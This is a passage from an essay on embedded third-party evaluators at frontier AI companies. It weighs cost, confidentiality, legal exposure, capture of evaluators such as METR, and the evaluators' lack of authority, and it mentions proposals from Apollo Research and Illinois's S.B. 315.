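Cost is probably the weakest objection. The upper estimate for an AAL-1 audit is about 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue at which SB 53 classes a developer as large. People with the right skills are scarcer than money. An evaluator who works permanently at one company can't test another's models, and the developer's own engineers must spend time explaining systems and supervising access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests standard contracts and a single contact person at each company, which would reduce the paperwork but not the shortage of people.

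Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An evaluator who works in the office will overhear things that have nothing to do with the assessment, and may later work for a competitor. Company laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they join a rival would reduce this risk. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor right away.

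The legal risk is harder to remove. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, while a competitor that refuses them does not. According to the proposal, developers will largely have to accept this risk, because finding improprieties is part of the purpose. That is a reasonable argument for compulsory assessments, but as long as assessments are voluntary, the risk gives the companies with the most to hide a good reason to refuse them.

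The third objection is capture, meaning that evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

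METR published its criticism of Anthropic's survey while Anthropic held a veto, so its record doesn't suggest that it simply approves what companies write. But it has admitted to holding back some unflattering claims, and working beside a company's staff for a year is likely to make publishing such claims harder. Excluding everyone with connections to the industry would leave very few qualified evaluators. Evaluators could instead rotate between companies, disclose their personal ties and have colleagues who are not embedded check their findings. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

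Apollo Research, one of the assessors OpenAI has chosen, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. This would at least make it obvious if a company's claims were too vague to test.

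None of these measures addresses Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Illinois's S.B. 315 partly changes this by requiring large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with the act, though the developers still hire the auditor themselves.
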